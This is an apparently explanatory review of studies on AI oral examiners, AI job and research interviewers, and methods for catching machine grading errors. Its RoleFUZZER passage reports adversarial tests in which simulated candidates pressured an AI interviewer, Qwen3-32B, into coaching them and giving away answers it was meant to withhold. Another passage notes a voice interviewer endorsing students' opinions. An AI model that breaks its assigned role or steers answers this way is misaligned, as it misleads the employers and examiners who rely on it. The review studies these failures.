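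Three agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 carried out the assessment. The examiner read the student's program and asked three questions about particular lines, with 16 minutes for the whole exam. A code reviewer marked the program without seeing the exam, and a grader marked the transcript without direct access to the program. The final grade was 75 per cent oral score and 25 per cent code quality. Marking the two separately makes it harder for tidy code to raise the oral score, though the grader saw the lines the examiner quoted and the examiner's provisional scores.

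The design left less to the examiner's discretion than NYU's first version. Staff checked a list of topics in advance, and ordinary software chose which to offer. Every exam began at medium difficulty. Strong answers led to harder questions and weak answers to easier ones, and the scoring table allowed higher marks for harder questions. In one exam, a student gave practical reasons for not printing messages inside a signal handler, the part of a program that responds to interruptions, but missed that printing there is unsafe. The examiner scored the answer 3 out of 5 and kept the next question at medium difficulty.

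Grading was very consistent, with an ICC of 0.978 when the grader marked 50 transcripts five more times. But students' oral scores on two different exercises correlated at only 0.313, close to the 0.34 between the two human-led exams in the course of 628 students. Some of the variation is real, since a student may understand one program better than another. By the standard formula for combining tests, measuring how well a student explains code in general with a reliability of 0.8 would take about nine such exams, or about two and a half hours at 16 minutes each.

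### What a correlation with average grades can establish

On the third exercise, oral scores had a rank correlation of 0.419 with students' average grades in the rest of their degree (95 per cent interval 0.294 to 0.523). The average of two oral scores correlated with those grades at 0.468. Oral scores had no detectable correlation with the quality of the same programs (−0.073, interval −0.205 to 0.063), and code quality had no detectable correlation with average grades.

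Researchers use such comparisons when they have no accepted standard to check a test against. A valid test should correlate with related measures (convergent validity) but not duplicate a measure of something else (discriminant validity). Sarne and colleagues set their thresholds before extracting the exam data, and the results met them. The correlation of 0.419 is good evidence that the oral scores are not just noise and that they contain information about students that the code marks do not.

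It is much weaker evidence that the scores measure understanding of the code. Suppose the grader rewarded only clear writing, so that its scores correlated at 0.7 with writing skill, and writing skill correlated at 0.6 with average grades. If nothing else linked scores and grades, they would correlate at 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. General exam technique could produce a similar figure. Students who typed more got higher oral scores, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.44. Controlling for length lowered the correlation with average grades from 0.415 to 0.349, so length explains some, but not most, of the relationship. The researchers did not measure writing skill separately.

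The lack of correlation with code quality is also hard to interpret, because students who understand their programs might be expected to write better ones. Sarne and colleagues suggest that when students can use AI, code quality is weak evidence about the student, but they did not test this. The code marks were also wrong on 148 of 216 submissions, where the reviewer deducted points for a fault in a file that staff had supplied. The course later gave each affected student 7 points back, but the correlation with the corrected marks was still almost zero, at 0.002.

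A correlation also doesn't show whether the marks are at the right level. No human examiner scored the students independently, though teaching assistants read samples of the transcripts and thought the scores were sound. Students appealed five oral scores, and the assistants upheld all five appeals. That is only about 1 per cent of the graded exams, but students are unlikely to appeal marks that are too high or errors they don't notice.

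At NYU, Illinois and Ohio State, people graded conversations that an AI had conducted, and the Bar-Ilan researchers plan to do the same. This tests the grading but not the questioning. To test both, a human and an AI would have to examine the same students separately on the same work, in random order and without seeing each other's marks. The study would also need a second human examiner, to show how closely two people agree when each asks their own questions.

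## How do AI interviewers compare with human ones in hiring and research?

Two studies of other kinds of interview randomly assigned people to a human or an AI interviewer, a comparison missing from the oral-exam research. The larger study involved applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines.

### The hiring experiment

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) describes an experiment with about 70,000 applicants. Those assigned to an AI interviewer were 12 per cent more likely to get a job offer than those assigned to a human recruiter. More of them started work and stayed, and the people hired were no less productive. But human recruiters made every hiring decision, so the experiment tested the AI's interviewing but not its grading.

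Jabarian and Henkel (2025), an earlier version of the same paper, describes the hiring process. The recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions received the applications between March and June 2025. Interviewers followed a guide with up to 14 topics, such as commuting, past jobs and career goals, and could adapt their follow-up questions. A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes. The AI spoke to applicants by phone and told them at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision. Applicants then took a test of English and analytical skills. A recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether the applicant was good enough.

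The firm assigned 40,103 eligible applications to the AI and 13,557 to human recruiters. Another 13,396 applicants could choose.

| Outcome, as a share of all applications assigned | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

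The AI interviews led to about one more offer per 100 applications. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, puts the increase in retention at 18 per cent.

Among everyone who accepted a job offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6 per cent more likely to start the job and stay for a month than those interviewed by a human. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* wrongly describes this figure as covering only people who started. Among those people, 82 per cent in both groups were still employed after a month. The AI interviews led to more people starting, and they were just as likely to stay.

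This is still good evidence for the AI interviews. If they had only made recruiters more lenient, the extra hires would probably have been weaker, and a smaller share of starters would have stayed. But a month is a short time, and people leave call-centre jobs for many reasons unrelated to how well recruiters chose them.

### Why did the AI interviews lead to more offers?

Jabarian and Henkel argue that the AI collected more useful information because it interviewed more consistently while still responding to each applicant, which they call "controlled variance". When many recruiters conduct the same interview, some of the differences between applicants' interviews come from the recruiters' own styles.

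The transcripts partly support this. In the 2025 version, Jabarian and Henkel used a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to classify transcripts from 34,109 applications. The median AI interview covered nine topics, compared with five for the median human interview. Human recruiters ended about a quarter of their interviews early because the applicant did not meet a requirement, while the AI ended 7 per cent early for that reason. The share of interviews classed as comprehensive differed much less, at 42 per cent for the AI and 39 per cent for humans.

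In the human-led interviews, applicants who had more exchanges with the recruiter and used a richer vocabulary were more likely to get an offer, while those who asked more questions were less likely to. The AI-led interviews had more of the features associated with offers and fewer of those associated with rejection.

However, recruiters may talk longer with applicants who already seem promising, in which case lengthening everyone's interview would not raise the number of offers. The number of topics covered also stopped predicting offers once the researchers accounted for test scores and other differences between applications.

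The two groups also differed in that recruiters had conducted the human interviews they judged but had not taken part in the AI ones. People may be more generous, or more patient, when they review a recording. Among walk-in applicants, recruiters gave AI interviews an average score of 2.01 out of 3 and their own interviews 1.90, mainly because they gave the AI interviews fewer of the lowest scores. To separate the effect of the AI interviewer from the effect of judging someone else's interview, the firm would have needed another group in which recruiters judged interviews conducted by their colleagues.

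Recruiters also relied less on the interview when the AI had conducted it. Among the walk-in applicants, an interview score one standard deviation higher went with a 9.1 percentage point higher chance of an offer after a human interview, but only 4.4 points after an AI one. Recruiters gave more weight to the language test when the AI had done the interview. This is a little surprising if the AI interviews were more informative, though recruiters may have trusted them too little.

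### Failures, delays and other jobs

The AI system failed in 7 per cent of its interviews, and in another 5 per cent the applicant refused to continue with an AI. The main results include these applicants, and the AI group still got more offers.

The AI saved interviewing time but did not speed up hiring. Among remote applicants who eventually started work, the median time from interview to offer was 6.69 days after an AI interview and 2.58 days after a human one. These figures measure elapsed time, not time spent reviewing. A recruiter can decide right after conducting an interview, while an AI interview has to wait for someone to review it. The whole process took a median of 22 days with the AI and 19 with a human, a difference that could be due to chance.

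In a survey completed by only 14 per cent of those invited, applicants were about equally satisfied with AI and human interviews but found the AI less natural. Fewer reported gender discrimination after AI interviews (3.3 per cent, compared with 6.0 per cent after human ones). When applicants could choose, 78 per cent picked the AI, and they had lower test scores on average than those who picked a human. An employer could therefore infer something about applicants from their choice. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model, based on the same experiment, in which such inferences help stronger applicants and harm weaker ones.

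The results may not carry over to other jobs. These were entry-level positions paying about $280 to $435 a month, and recruiters judged interviews on experience, spoken English, salary expectations and the risk that the applicant would soon leave. An interview for an engineering job has to test technical reasoning, and the interviewer must notice when a fluent explanation is wrong. Jabarian has cautioned that current voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best. (Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the experiment ended.)

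### When the machine assesses the interview

In a field experiment led from Monash University in Australia, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026, *A Brave New World of Hiring*) advertised three technology jobs in the United States in 2024 and received 3,296 applications. They randomly assigned applicants to a recorded interview, a live online interview or no interview. In the recorded interviews, applicants submitted answers through an online platform and nobody asked follow-up questions. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool then independently scored 1,019 interviews.

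A year later, the researchers checked the applicants' careers on LinkedIn. The AI's scores generally predicted whether applicants had found a job, and how senior it was, at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores did. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day and depended heavily on the answer to the first question. The recruiters also bunched their scores together more than the AI did, the opposite of the pattern at the three UK universities, where the machine graders bunched the marks.

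The AI gave women and underrepresented racial minorities higher scores than the recruiters did, and gave men, white applicants and Asian applicants lower ones. Shortlisting by its scores would have raised the share of women by over 10 percentage points. This difference alone doesn't show which scores were fairer.

Later employment is also an imperfect test of a hiring score. According to Avery and colleagues, most Fortune 100 companies use the tool. If other employers screened the same applicants with it or something similar, its scores would have affected who got a job. The scores could then predict employment without measuring ability well. The result also concerns one commercial product, so it is weak evidence about a general-purpose language model prompted to score interviews.

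Recorded interviews reduced the share of applicants who continued by 45 percentage points compared with no interview, while live interviews reduced it by 17 points. The drop was largest among women, and many of the best-qualified applicants also left, so an assessment can miss good candidates even if it is accurate for everyone who finishes. Long AI interviews with follow-up questions may have the same problem. In *Better Together* (2025), 1,108 of 4,323 invited candidates completed one that took 30 to 40 minutes, but there is no comparable figure for a human interview.

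### Good probing and how it fails

Much of an interviewer's skill lies in probing for detail without suggesting an answer. Suppose an applicant says, "A customer was furious, but we sorted it out after my manager stepped in." A good probe would be, "What had you tried before your manager stepped in?" The answer should help to show what the applicant can do alone. An interviewer could also go wrong in several ways:

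| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Leading question | "So you apologised and offered a refund?" |
| Several questions at once | "What did you try, how did the customer react, and what would you change?" |
| Missed cue | Asking what made the customer angry, and never returning to the manager |
| Moving on too soon | "Great. What salary are you looking for?" |
| Leaving the role | "A strong answer would mention staying calm and following up." |

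Researchers have counted how often interviewers probe deeper, ask multiple questions at once and depart from their role. Evidence on leading questions and missed cues is mostly anecdotal, partly because someone has to read the whole conversation to see what the interviewer should have noticed.

### Human and AI interviewers in research

Social scientists hope to use AI to interview far more people than they could themselves. *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI interviewers by randomly assigning 41 university students to one or the other for a text chat about seeking help with their studies. The human interviewers were two people with some training in interviewing. The AI was OpenHermes 2.5, a small open-weight model based on Mistral 7B. It is now old and much weaker than current models.

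| Measure | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 28.3 minutes | 28.9 minutes |
| Average number of questions answered | 14 | 31 |
| Average text from the student | 1,968 characters | 3,244 characters |
| Average length of an answer | 150 characters | 112 characters |
| Specificity of answers, from 1 to 5 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Relevance of answers, from 1 to 5 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

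The AI collected 65 per cent more text mainly because it asked more questions. The chat format gave the AI a large advantage, since it took about 3 seconds to produce each question and the humans took 39. At that rate, students with a human interviewer spent about nine minutes of the interview waiting. Spoken interviews would remove most of this delay. The number of questions also depended on the researchers' settings, and seven of the 20 AI interviews reached the limit of 44.

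More text is useful only if it contains enough detail. Two coders rated the specificity of a sample of answers and found no statistically significant difference between the AI and human interviews. But with 41 students, the results are consistent with a human advantage of up to about 0.7 points on the five-point scale or an AI advantage of nearly 0.4, so they don't establish that the two were equally good. The relevance ratings rule out a difference of more than about a tenth of a point, but nearly every answer got the top rating, so the measure could only detect answers that were clearly off-topic.

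Two other results count against the AI. Five of the 20 students it interviewed used a button to skip questions, 22 times in total, while none of the 21 students with a human interviewer did. The AI also malfunctioned on the first day, repeating questions and once producing long passages unrelated to the interview. Guven and colleagues discarded all four AI interviews from that day and revised the system. The comparison therefore covers only the revised AI, whereas the hiring results include failed interviews.

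### Breakdowns and trust in voice interviews

In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a voice version of GPT-4o from June 2025 interviewed 15 students about their use of AI, and the researchers classified each of its 428 turns. The AI probed for an example or more detail in only 21 turns. In another 116, it only acknowledged the answer, often with stock phrases such as "wow, that's interesting".

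The AI was instructed to ask one question at a time, but 29 per cent of its questioning turns contained at least two, close to the 31 per cent in NYU's first oral exam. Some of these turns may have included probes, so the true number of probes could be higher. The researchers settled the classifications by discussion and did not measure how often they agreed beforehand.

They identified four kinds of breakdown. Students often answered only the first of several questions, so the answers to the others were lost. The AI also interrupted students, paused for so long that they wondered whether it was still working, and ended one interview while the student was still engaged.

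The AI also sometimes endorsed students' opinions. After one student described possible uses of AI at work, it replied that AI could "definitely speed up learning processes". Taking a position like this may influence the next answer, much as a leading question would. Zhang and colleagues did not count how often this happened or test whether it changed what students said.

In follow-up interviews with a human, five of the 15 students said they had felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody was judging them. But some put in less effort, including one who "just didn't feel the need to delve deeper" into every answer. Although the researchers had not mentioned hiring, several students brought up job interviews and thought that an employer who used an AI interviewer might not care enough to meet applicants. Their trust in an AI interviewer depended partly on what was at stake,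 and a better conversation might not change that. The study had no human-led interview on the same subject, so it can't show how many of these problems a human interviewer would have avoided.

### Staying in the interviewer's role

An interviewer should not coach a candidate, but language models are trained to be helpful. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) tested this conflict by giving an AI job interviewer four principles, covering fairness, structured assessment, confidentiality and the limits of its role. A second language model played candidates whose goals put pressure on those principles, and a third judged each reply.

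With Qwen3-32B as the interviewer, 81 per cent of conversations contained a clear breach of structured assessment, for example when the model supplied an answer it was supposed to withhold. Breaches were most common when the candidate tried to redirect the conversation. When the researchers varied scenarios that had caused a clear breach by this interviewer, 61 per cent of the new conversations produced the same kind of breach.

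An ordinary interview would probably go wrong less often, because the researchers were searching for scenarios that caused failures. They also counted a conversation as a failure if just one of its eight replies was bad. If each reply had an independent 19 per cent chance of a clear breach, about 81 per cent of conversations would contain at least one. Even one such reply can still matter in a real interview, since the transcript may then overstate what the candidate knows. The test had no human interviewers, who also sometimes help candidates they like.

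### What can an employer infer from a transcript?

A transcript can also understate what a candidate knows. If an interviewer never asks how an applicant handles complaints, the lack of an answer is not evidence that the applicant handles them badly. *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) therefore separates positive evidence of a skill, negative evidence and insufficient evidence. An applicant's description of shouting at a customer is negative evidence, while "I dealt with it" alone is insufficient evidence.

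Alsayed tested several automated assessors that could recommend for or against an applicant or defer the decision. On 216 AI-written answers, an assessor that sorted evidence into these three categories made 200 recommendations, nine of which disagreed with the reference labels. Stricter rules, including checking quotations and requiring the same verdict when an answer was reworded, reduced this to seven of 184. But the rewording rule blocked 11 recommendations, ten of which had agreed with the labels. The results are weak evidence about real applicants because AI wrote the answers and helped produce the labels.

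Even a long interview may not contain the information an employer wants. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a language model interview 46 adults in writing for about an hour. It asked ten questions about their lives and personalities, then three to five follow-ups based on their answers. The participants also chose what they would do in 25 dilemmas that set one value or obligation against another. GPT-5 tried to predict these choices from the interviews.

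It was right 40.0 per cent of the time with the full interview and 39.2 per cent with no information about the person. Guessing the most common answer among the other participants was right 40.7 per cent of the time. For the 26 people who also answered four fixed follow-up questions, accuracy was 40.2 per cent with the AI's tailored follow-ups and 39.4 per cent with the fixed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

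The interviews were better at revealing personality type. GPT-5 named two possible Myers–Briggs types for each person, and adding the follow-ups raised the share of people with a correct match from 33 to 54 per cent. This is limited evidence that interviews reveal traits, because the types were self-reported and predictions of the Big Five traits, a more established measure of personality, hardly improved (from 60.4 to 61.7 per cent).

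The problem seems to be mainly what the interviews asked. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, examined 453 of GPT-5's wrong predictions. For 85 per cent of them, it found nothing in the transcript that pointed to the person's actual choice. A person might describe themselves as loyal, for example, without saying whether they would report a friend for cheating. Su and colleagues recommend asking about past decisions that closely resemble the ones to be predicted. An employer could ask what an applicant did the last time a customer demanded something against company policy, instead of inferring how they would act from a general account of their character. The researchers have not yet tested such questions, and their fixed follow-ups, which came closer to this approach, did not improve the predictions.

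## Which remedies reduce grading errors?

A doubtful mark is easier to correct than an interviewer's missed question, because the script can be marked again as long as it exists. Many remedies therefore collect more marks for the same script from other models, repeated runs or people. The extra marks help only if their errors differ from those of the first. Other remedies give the grader a better rubric or have it compare scripts instead of marking them.

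### Panels of models

Suppose a grader's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. If three such graders make independent errors, the errors partly cancel, and those of the average mark have a standard deviation of 10/√3, or about 5.8 points. If the errors of any two graders correlate at r, the figure for the average of k graders is

10 × √(r + (1 − r)/k)

In the three-university study, the models' errors correlated at about 0.75. At that level, averaging three graders' scores reduces the error only to 9.1 points, and averaging an unlimited number would still leave 8.7, because averaging can't remove the part of the error that all the graders share.

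Voting also works best when graders make independent errors. If three graders are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. If they always go wrong on the same scripts, the majority is still right only 80 per cent of the time, and every wrong verdict is unanimous. Letting the models read one another's marks, as NYU did, makes those marks even less independent.

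Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, tested whether agreement between models is evidence that they are right. They took 100 segments of mathematics tutoring from the online company Third Space Learning, each containing a wrong answer. The grader had to label the cause of the error: the pupil was unsure, used numbers from another problem, chose the wrong operation, misunderstood the mathematics (a "conceptual gap") or slipped while using a correct method. A sixth label meant that the transcript did not contain enough information to tell.

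Two researchers and three models labelled the same segments with the same instructions. The researchers worked independently, then settled their 29 disagreements without seeing the models' labels.

| Comparison | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| The two researchers, before discussion | 0.588 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and the settled human labels | 0.524 |
| Claude Opus 5 and the settled human labels | 0.559 |
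| Gemini 3.5 Flash and the settled human labels | 0.597 |
| Majority vote of the three models and the settled human labels | 0.568 |
| Any two models | 0.755 to 0.781 |

The majority vote did no better than Gemini alone. A newer Gemini model at maximum reasoning effort reached 0.594, so extra computing did not help either.

The models diagnosed conceptual gaps too readily, and this was their most common mistake whatever the right label was. The researchers found too little information for a diagnosis in 21 segments, while each model gave that label to only 9 or 10. All three models diagnosed a conceptual gap in one segment where the pupil had correctly stated two steps before the transcript became unclear partway through a division. A teacher who trusted the models might reteach something the pupil already understood.

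Wrong human labels can make accurate models appear to make the same errors, as may have happened at the three universities. That is less likely here, because two people had settled the disputed labels and the models' mistakes were mostly in one direction. But the sample probably exaggerates the bias, because Cohn and colleagues selected extra segments that a language model had provisionally labeled as showing conceptual gaps, wrong operations or slips. A segment that the model had wrongly labeled as showing a conceptual gap was therefore more likely to be included than one it had correctly left undiagnosed.

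The task was also hard for people. The models matched the labels the two researchers settled on about as well as the researchers had initially matched each other. But using settled labels, like using averaged marks, favors the models in such a comparison.

*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, November 2026) seems more encouraging. The study used 631 German answers from an online-reasoning test for economics and medical students. Two to five people marked each answer. The researchers replaced one human rater at a time with an open-weight model and recalculated the agreement within the group. For 91 of 103 marking criteria, at least one replacement maintained or raised agreement.

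However, this "ensemble" uses whichever combination of model and prompt did best on each criterion, rather than taking a vote. The researchers identified these combinations afterwards, from an average of about 200 replacements per criterion. Agreement fell in all but 14.6 per cent of replacements. A university would have to choose a combination in advance, and one that did best partly by luck would do worse on new answers. Baumartz and colleagues call these best-case results.

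The human raters also set a low standard. They reached even tentatively acceptable agreement on only 5 of the 31 economics criteria. On whether answers to one task had a clear conclusion, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.04, so almost any replacement could match it. When the researchers replaced two human raters instead of one, the number of criteria that passed in the main study rose from 89 to 93. They note that models tend to agree with one another more than people do. The tutoring study's results are a reason for caution, because agreement in a group also rises when two members share a bias.

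### Better rubrics

A rubric can reduce an error that every model shares if the error comes from a lack of information about what should earn marks. In *SoK*, a survey of the grading of legal writing, Nagl (2026) concludes that task-specific criteria do more than anything else to bring machine marks closer to human ones.

In one study of German law exams in the survey, giving the grader both a sample solution and a marking scheme, rather than neither, raised its agreement with human marks (QWK) from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law, though the public-law exam had only 16 scripts. The marking scheme helped GPT-5 more than the sample solution did, but the same documents made GPT-5.1 less accurate. In another study, of 205 scripts from four American law-school exams, GPT-5's grades correlated with the professors' at 0.78 to 0.93 with a condensed version of the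 professor's rubric, and at 0.66 to 0.80 without one. Asking for a separate score on each part of the rubric did not improve the results further.

Other studies found no benefit from a fuller rubric. At the three UK universities, it helped none of the models and made Gemini less accurate. Baumartz and colleagues cite a study of essays by English learners in which more detailed rubrics made no statistically significant difference. A rubric may help mainly by supplying information the model lacks, which would explain why the results differ between studies. A general rubric might include a criterion such as "a clear argument", which a model can recognise about as well without the rubric. A marking scheme for a legal case, by contrast, lists the issues that a good answer has to raise.

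Grading with task-specific criteria can still miss serious errors. Nagl describes a Polish study in which a model had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis. The model gave three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100, whereas the examiners had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental legal errors. If a rubric adds up points for separate elements, a fatal error may lower the score by only a few points. Nagl recommends defining such errors in advance, although nobody has tested whether that would have changed these marks.

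The wording of a single criterion can also cause many errors. *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* (Korthals, Akrong and colleagues, 2026) describes a rubric under which students lost a point unless they "explicitly" mentioned division by zero. GPT-4o often penalised students who had written that you cannot divide by 0. The researchers changed the rubric to accept any answer that "somehow" explained or mentioned division by zero, and the share of wrong scores fell from 45 to 14 per cent. Different models did the marking the second time, so the wording may not explain the whole improvement.

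Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues (2026) describe the opposite problem in *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments*. One of their early marking keys gave 4 points out of 10 for factorising an expression correctly, and the model awarded those points for any factorisation, even an irrelevant one. They now recommend dividing a solution into steps worth 2 or 3 points each, naming the other methods that deserve credit, and stating which omissions should not lose points. They also avoid vague phrases such as "partial credit".

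Even when an alternative method has been named, the examiner must decide how many marks it should earn. In an example from Nagl, part A of a legal question is worth 4 points and part B is worth 6. A student gives a defensible answer to A that means B never arises. The examiner then has to choose a fair total, because the student can earn at most 4 points out of 10, but reducing the total to 4 would give full marks for shorter work. Nagl found no study that had tested a machine grader of legal answers on such alternative solutions, or on errors carried over from an earlier step.

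### Flagging doubtful marks for people

In SURE, a method from Korthals and colleagues, a model scores each answer 20 times. The most common score becomes the mark, and the share of runs that produced it measures certainty. If that share is below 0.7, a person marks the answer instead.

The researchers tried SURE on the work of 46 students in a programming course for psychologists at the University of Amsterdam. Three or four people had marked each answer, and the researchers counted their most common score as correct. They set the 0.7 threshold on one assignment and tested it on four others. They simulated regrading by replacing each flagged score with one that a randomly chosen human grader had already given that answer.

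With three small OpenAI models combined, 26 to 56 per cent of the automatic assignment grades fell within the range of the human ones. Regrading raised this to between 85 and 91 per cent and cut the largest miss from 3.2 points to 0.4 on the Dutch ten-point scale. The method saved 26 to 58 per cent of human marking time.

Korthals and colleagues then repeated the test with three larger models, running each one seven times per answer. The table shows the results for students' overall course grades:

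| Grader | Within human range, automatic | Within human range, after regrading | Largest miss after regrading | Marking time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 87% | 0.5 | 93–96% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17% | 39% | 0.9 | 83–85% |
| Codestral 25.01 | 0% | 13% | 1.0 | 50–55% |
| All three combined | 24% | 96% | 0.3 | 39–42% |

As an automatic grader, the panel of GPT-5 and two weaker models was far worse than GPT-5 alone, because the weaker models often outvoted it. But the models' disagreements sent many more answers to a person, including some that GPT-5 consistently got wrong. A panel can therefore help find doubtful marks even when its grades are poor.

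The 96 per cent figure partly reflects how much grading people still did. The replacement scores came from the same people whose grades defined the human range, so replacing enough scores would bring almost any grader's results within that range. To show how much the flags contribute, the researchers would have needed to compare SURE with regrading the same number of randomly chosen answers.

SURE can't catch errors that a model makes consistently. If a model gives an answer the same wrong score with probability 0.95 on each run, its certainty will fall below 0.7 in only about 1 in 30,000 sets of 20 runs. More runs would make a flag even less likely. Stronger models may make fewer errors but repeat them more consistently. GPT-5 gained relatively little from flagging because its scores seldom varied.

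Nagl therefore recommends that people also check any script that is close to the pass mark or takes an unexpected approach, even when the model's confidence is high. A school could add a random sample of unflagged scripts to estimate how many high-confidence errors go undetected. People can still end up doing most of the marking. In one calculus exam that Nagl cites, they had to mark about 70 per cent of the items for the overall results to match human accuracy.

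### Checking every mark

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues had people check every mark that GPT-5.1 suggested for handwritten answers in two mathematics courses at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. The model scored each answer five times. A grader then saw the answer, the five scores and the model's reasons, and accepted or changed the suggested mark. Variation between the five scores did not identify errors as the researchers had hoped, because no threshold reliably separated harmless variation from real mistakes. Human and machine marks differed by an unusually large amount in about 3 per cent of comparisons.

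The suggested mark was the highest of the five scores. This protects students from a stray low score, but it also raises marks in general. If the five scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest will be about 1.2 points above their average.

In a timed trial with six graders, checking the machine's marks took 23 per cent less time than marking from scratch. The 95 per cent interval runs from 1.1 to 40.5 per cent, so the saving could be very small.

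The graders' marks were also typically closer to the machine's when they could see its suggestion, which the researchers attribute to anchoring. Agreement from graders who have seen the machine's mark is therefore weak evidence that the mark is right. Graders who had not seen the suggestions provide a fairer comparison. Their marks typically differed from the machine's by 1 point out of 10, the same as the typical gap between two of them. Nagl suggests that examiners form their own view of a script before looking at the machine's mark, and notes that nobody has tested how often examiners catch a wrong mark that the machine gives confidently.

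### Comparing scripts instead of marking them

In comparative judgement, a judge sees two scripts and picks the better one. After many such choices, a statistical model places all the scripts on one scale. In the common Bradley–Terry model, the probability that script A beats script B depends on the difference between their qualities, q:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q_A − q_B)))

A script one unit above another should win 73 per cent of comparisons between them. Since 100 scripts make 4,950 possible pairs, each script is usually compared with only a sample of the others.

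Comparing scripts with each other, instead of marking each one separately, removes two sources of error. One is severity, because a harsh judge and a lenient one can make the same choices. The other is bunching marks in the middle, because a model that does this may still put scripts in the right order. Comparison produces only a ranking, so a school that wants grades has to include some scripts whose grades people have already agreed on.

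Nagl's survey cites JudgmentBench, which used AI-written legal answers produced at three levels of quality. When practising lawyers compared answers in pairs, their choices correlated with the intended order at 0.91, while their rubric scores correlated with it at 0.15. GPT-5.4 showed a smaller difference between the two methods, matching the lawyers' order at 0.38 with comparisons and 0.20 with the rubric.

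Real scripts are harder to compare because one student may do better on one issue and worse on another. In the study of American law-school exams, comparing scripts using the rubric was no more accurate than marking each one with it. But Baumartz and colleagues cite evidence that, for essays, ranking pairs usually worked better than other ways of prompting five older models.

Comparison still leaves some errors in place. If a model's judgements favor polished style, swapping the order of a pair won't reveal it. That bias would affect every comparison and could produce a ranking that is very consistent but wrong. A list of wins and losses also doesn't tell students what to improve. No More Marking sells AI comparative judgement to schools, so a school should look for an independent test before relying on the company's accuracy figures.

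### Testing a grader on local scripts

A school's own test should cover the complete procedure, including any human checks. At least two people should mark each script without seeing each other's marks or the machine's. The number of scripts needed depends on what the school wants to detect:

| Double-marked scripts | 95% interval if the correlation is 0.70 | Margin of error for average bias, if individual gaps have a standard deviation of 8 points | Chance of seeing no serious error, if 3% of marks have one |
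|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.52 to 0.82 | ±2.2 points | 22% |
| 100 | 0.58 to 0.79 | ±1.6 points | 5% |
| 200 | 0.62 to 0.76 | ±1.1 points | 0.2% |

About 100 scripts would be a reasonable start for a single exam. Measuring the rate of serious errors, or comparing groups of students, would take more. These scripts should be separate from the ones used to choose the prompt, since the chosen prompt will look better than it is on the scripts used to choose it. If the school plans to use the grader on new questions, Nagl advises testing it on questions not used to develop it. A course with thousands of marked answers could also use some of them for fine-tuning, which greatly reduced errors at KAUST.

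The most useful results are the gap between the two human markers, the machine's gap from each of them, its average bias, and the spread of its marks. The school should also count the students the machine would wrongly pass and those it would wrongly fail, because an average can hide both. If each script has two human marks, the school can calculate PRMSE, which allows for noise in those marks.

Nitay Calderon and two colleagues devised the alternative annotator test in 2025 to assess whether a model could replace one of a group of human markers. The test requires at least three markers and can work with 50 to 100 scripts. If the markers are A, B and C, the first step is to set A aside and check, for each script, whether A's mark or the model's is closer to the marks of B and C. A tie counts for both A and the model.

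Suppose examiner A does at least as well as the model on 70 per cent of scripts, and the model does at least as well as A on 60 per cent. The test subtracts an allowance from A's figure because people cost more than models. The suggested allowance for skilled markers is 15 percentage points, which lowers A's figure to 55 per cent. The model beats A if its lead over this lower figure is too large to be chance. The test repeats this for examiners B and C, and the model passes if it beats at least half of the examiners.

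A model can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the people it would replace. A school that cares more about accuracy than cost could set the allowance to zero. In Baumartz and colleagues' study, at least one combination of model and prompt passed on 90 of the 103 criteria with the usual allowance, but the human raters had disagreed on many of those criteria. Nagl mentions a grader of Swiss law exams that passed against three experts whose QWK with one another was only 0.49. A school with only two markers for each script could instead use the third-marker comparison from the KAUST study. Neither method can detect a mistake that all the human markers make.

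## What happens when machine grades count, and who must check them?

In 2025, a computer gave the wrong score to about 1,400 of the roughly 750,000 essays pupils wrote for the Massachusetts state tests. The state corrected the scores, but apparently only because a teacher noticed that something was wrong.

### The Massachusetts error

Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* that a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed scores that did not fit the essays and told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, said that two essays seemed to be off by one and two points. A third had received a zero out of seven, but Crocker-Roberge gave it a six in her own re-marking, which was not the official rescore. After the state education department heard about the problem, its contractor,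 Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. The department also rechecked the spread of scores in randomly chosen batches.

The department blamed a temporary technical issue. Some details of the story are inconsistent. The department said the fault affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays across 145 districts is nearly ten per district. Crocker-Roberge dated the teacher's discovery to mid-July, but the period for reporting errors opened on 6 August, according to the department's *2025 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* (2025).

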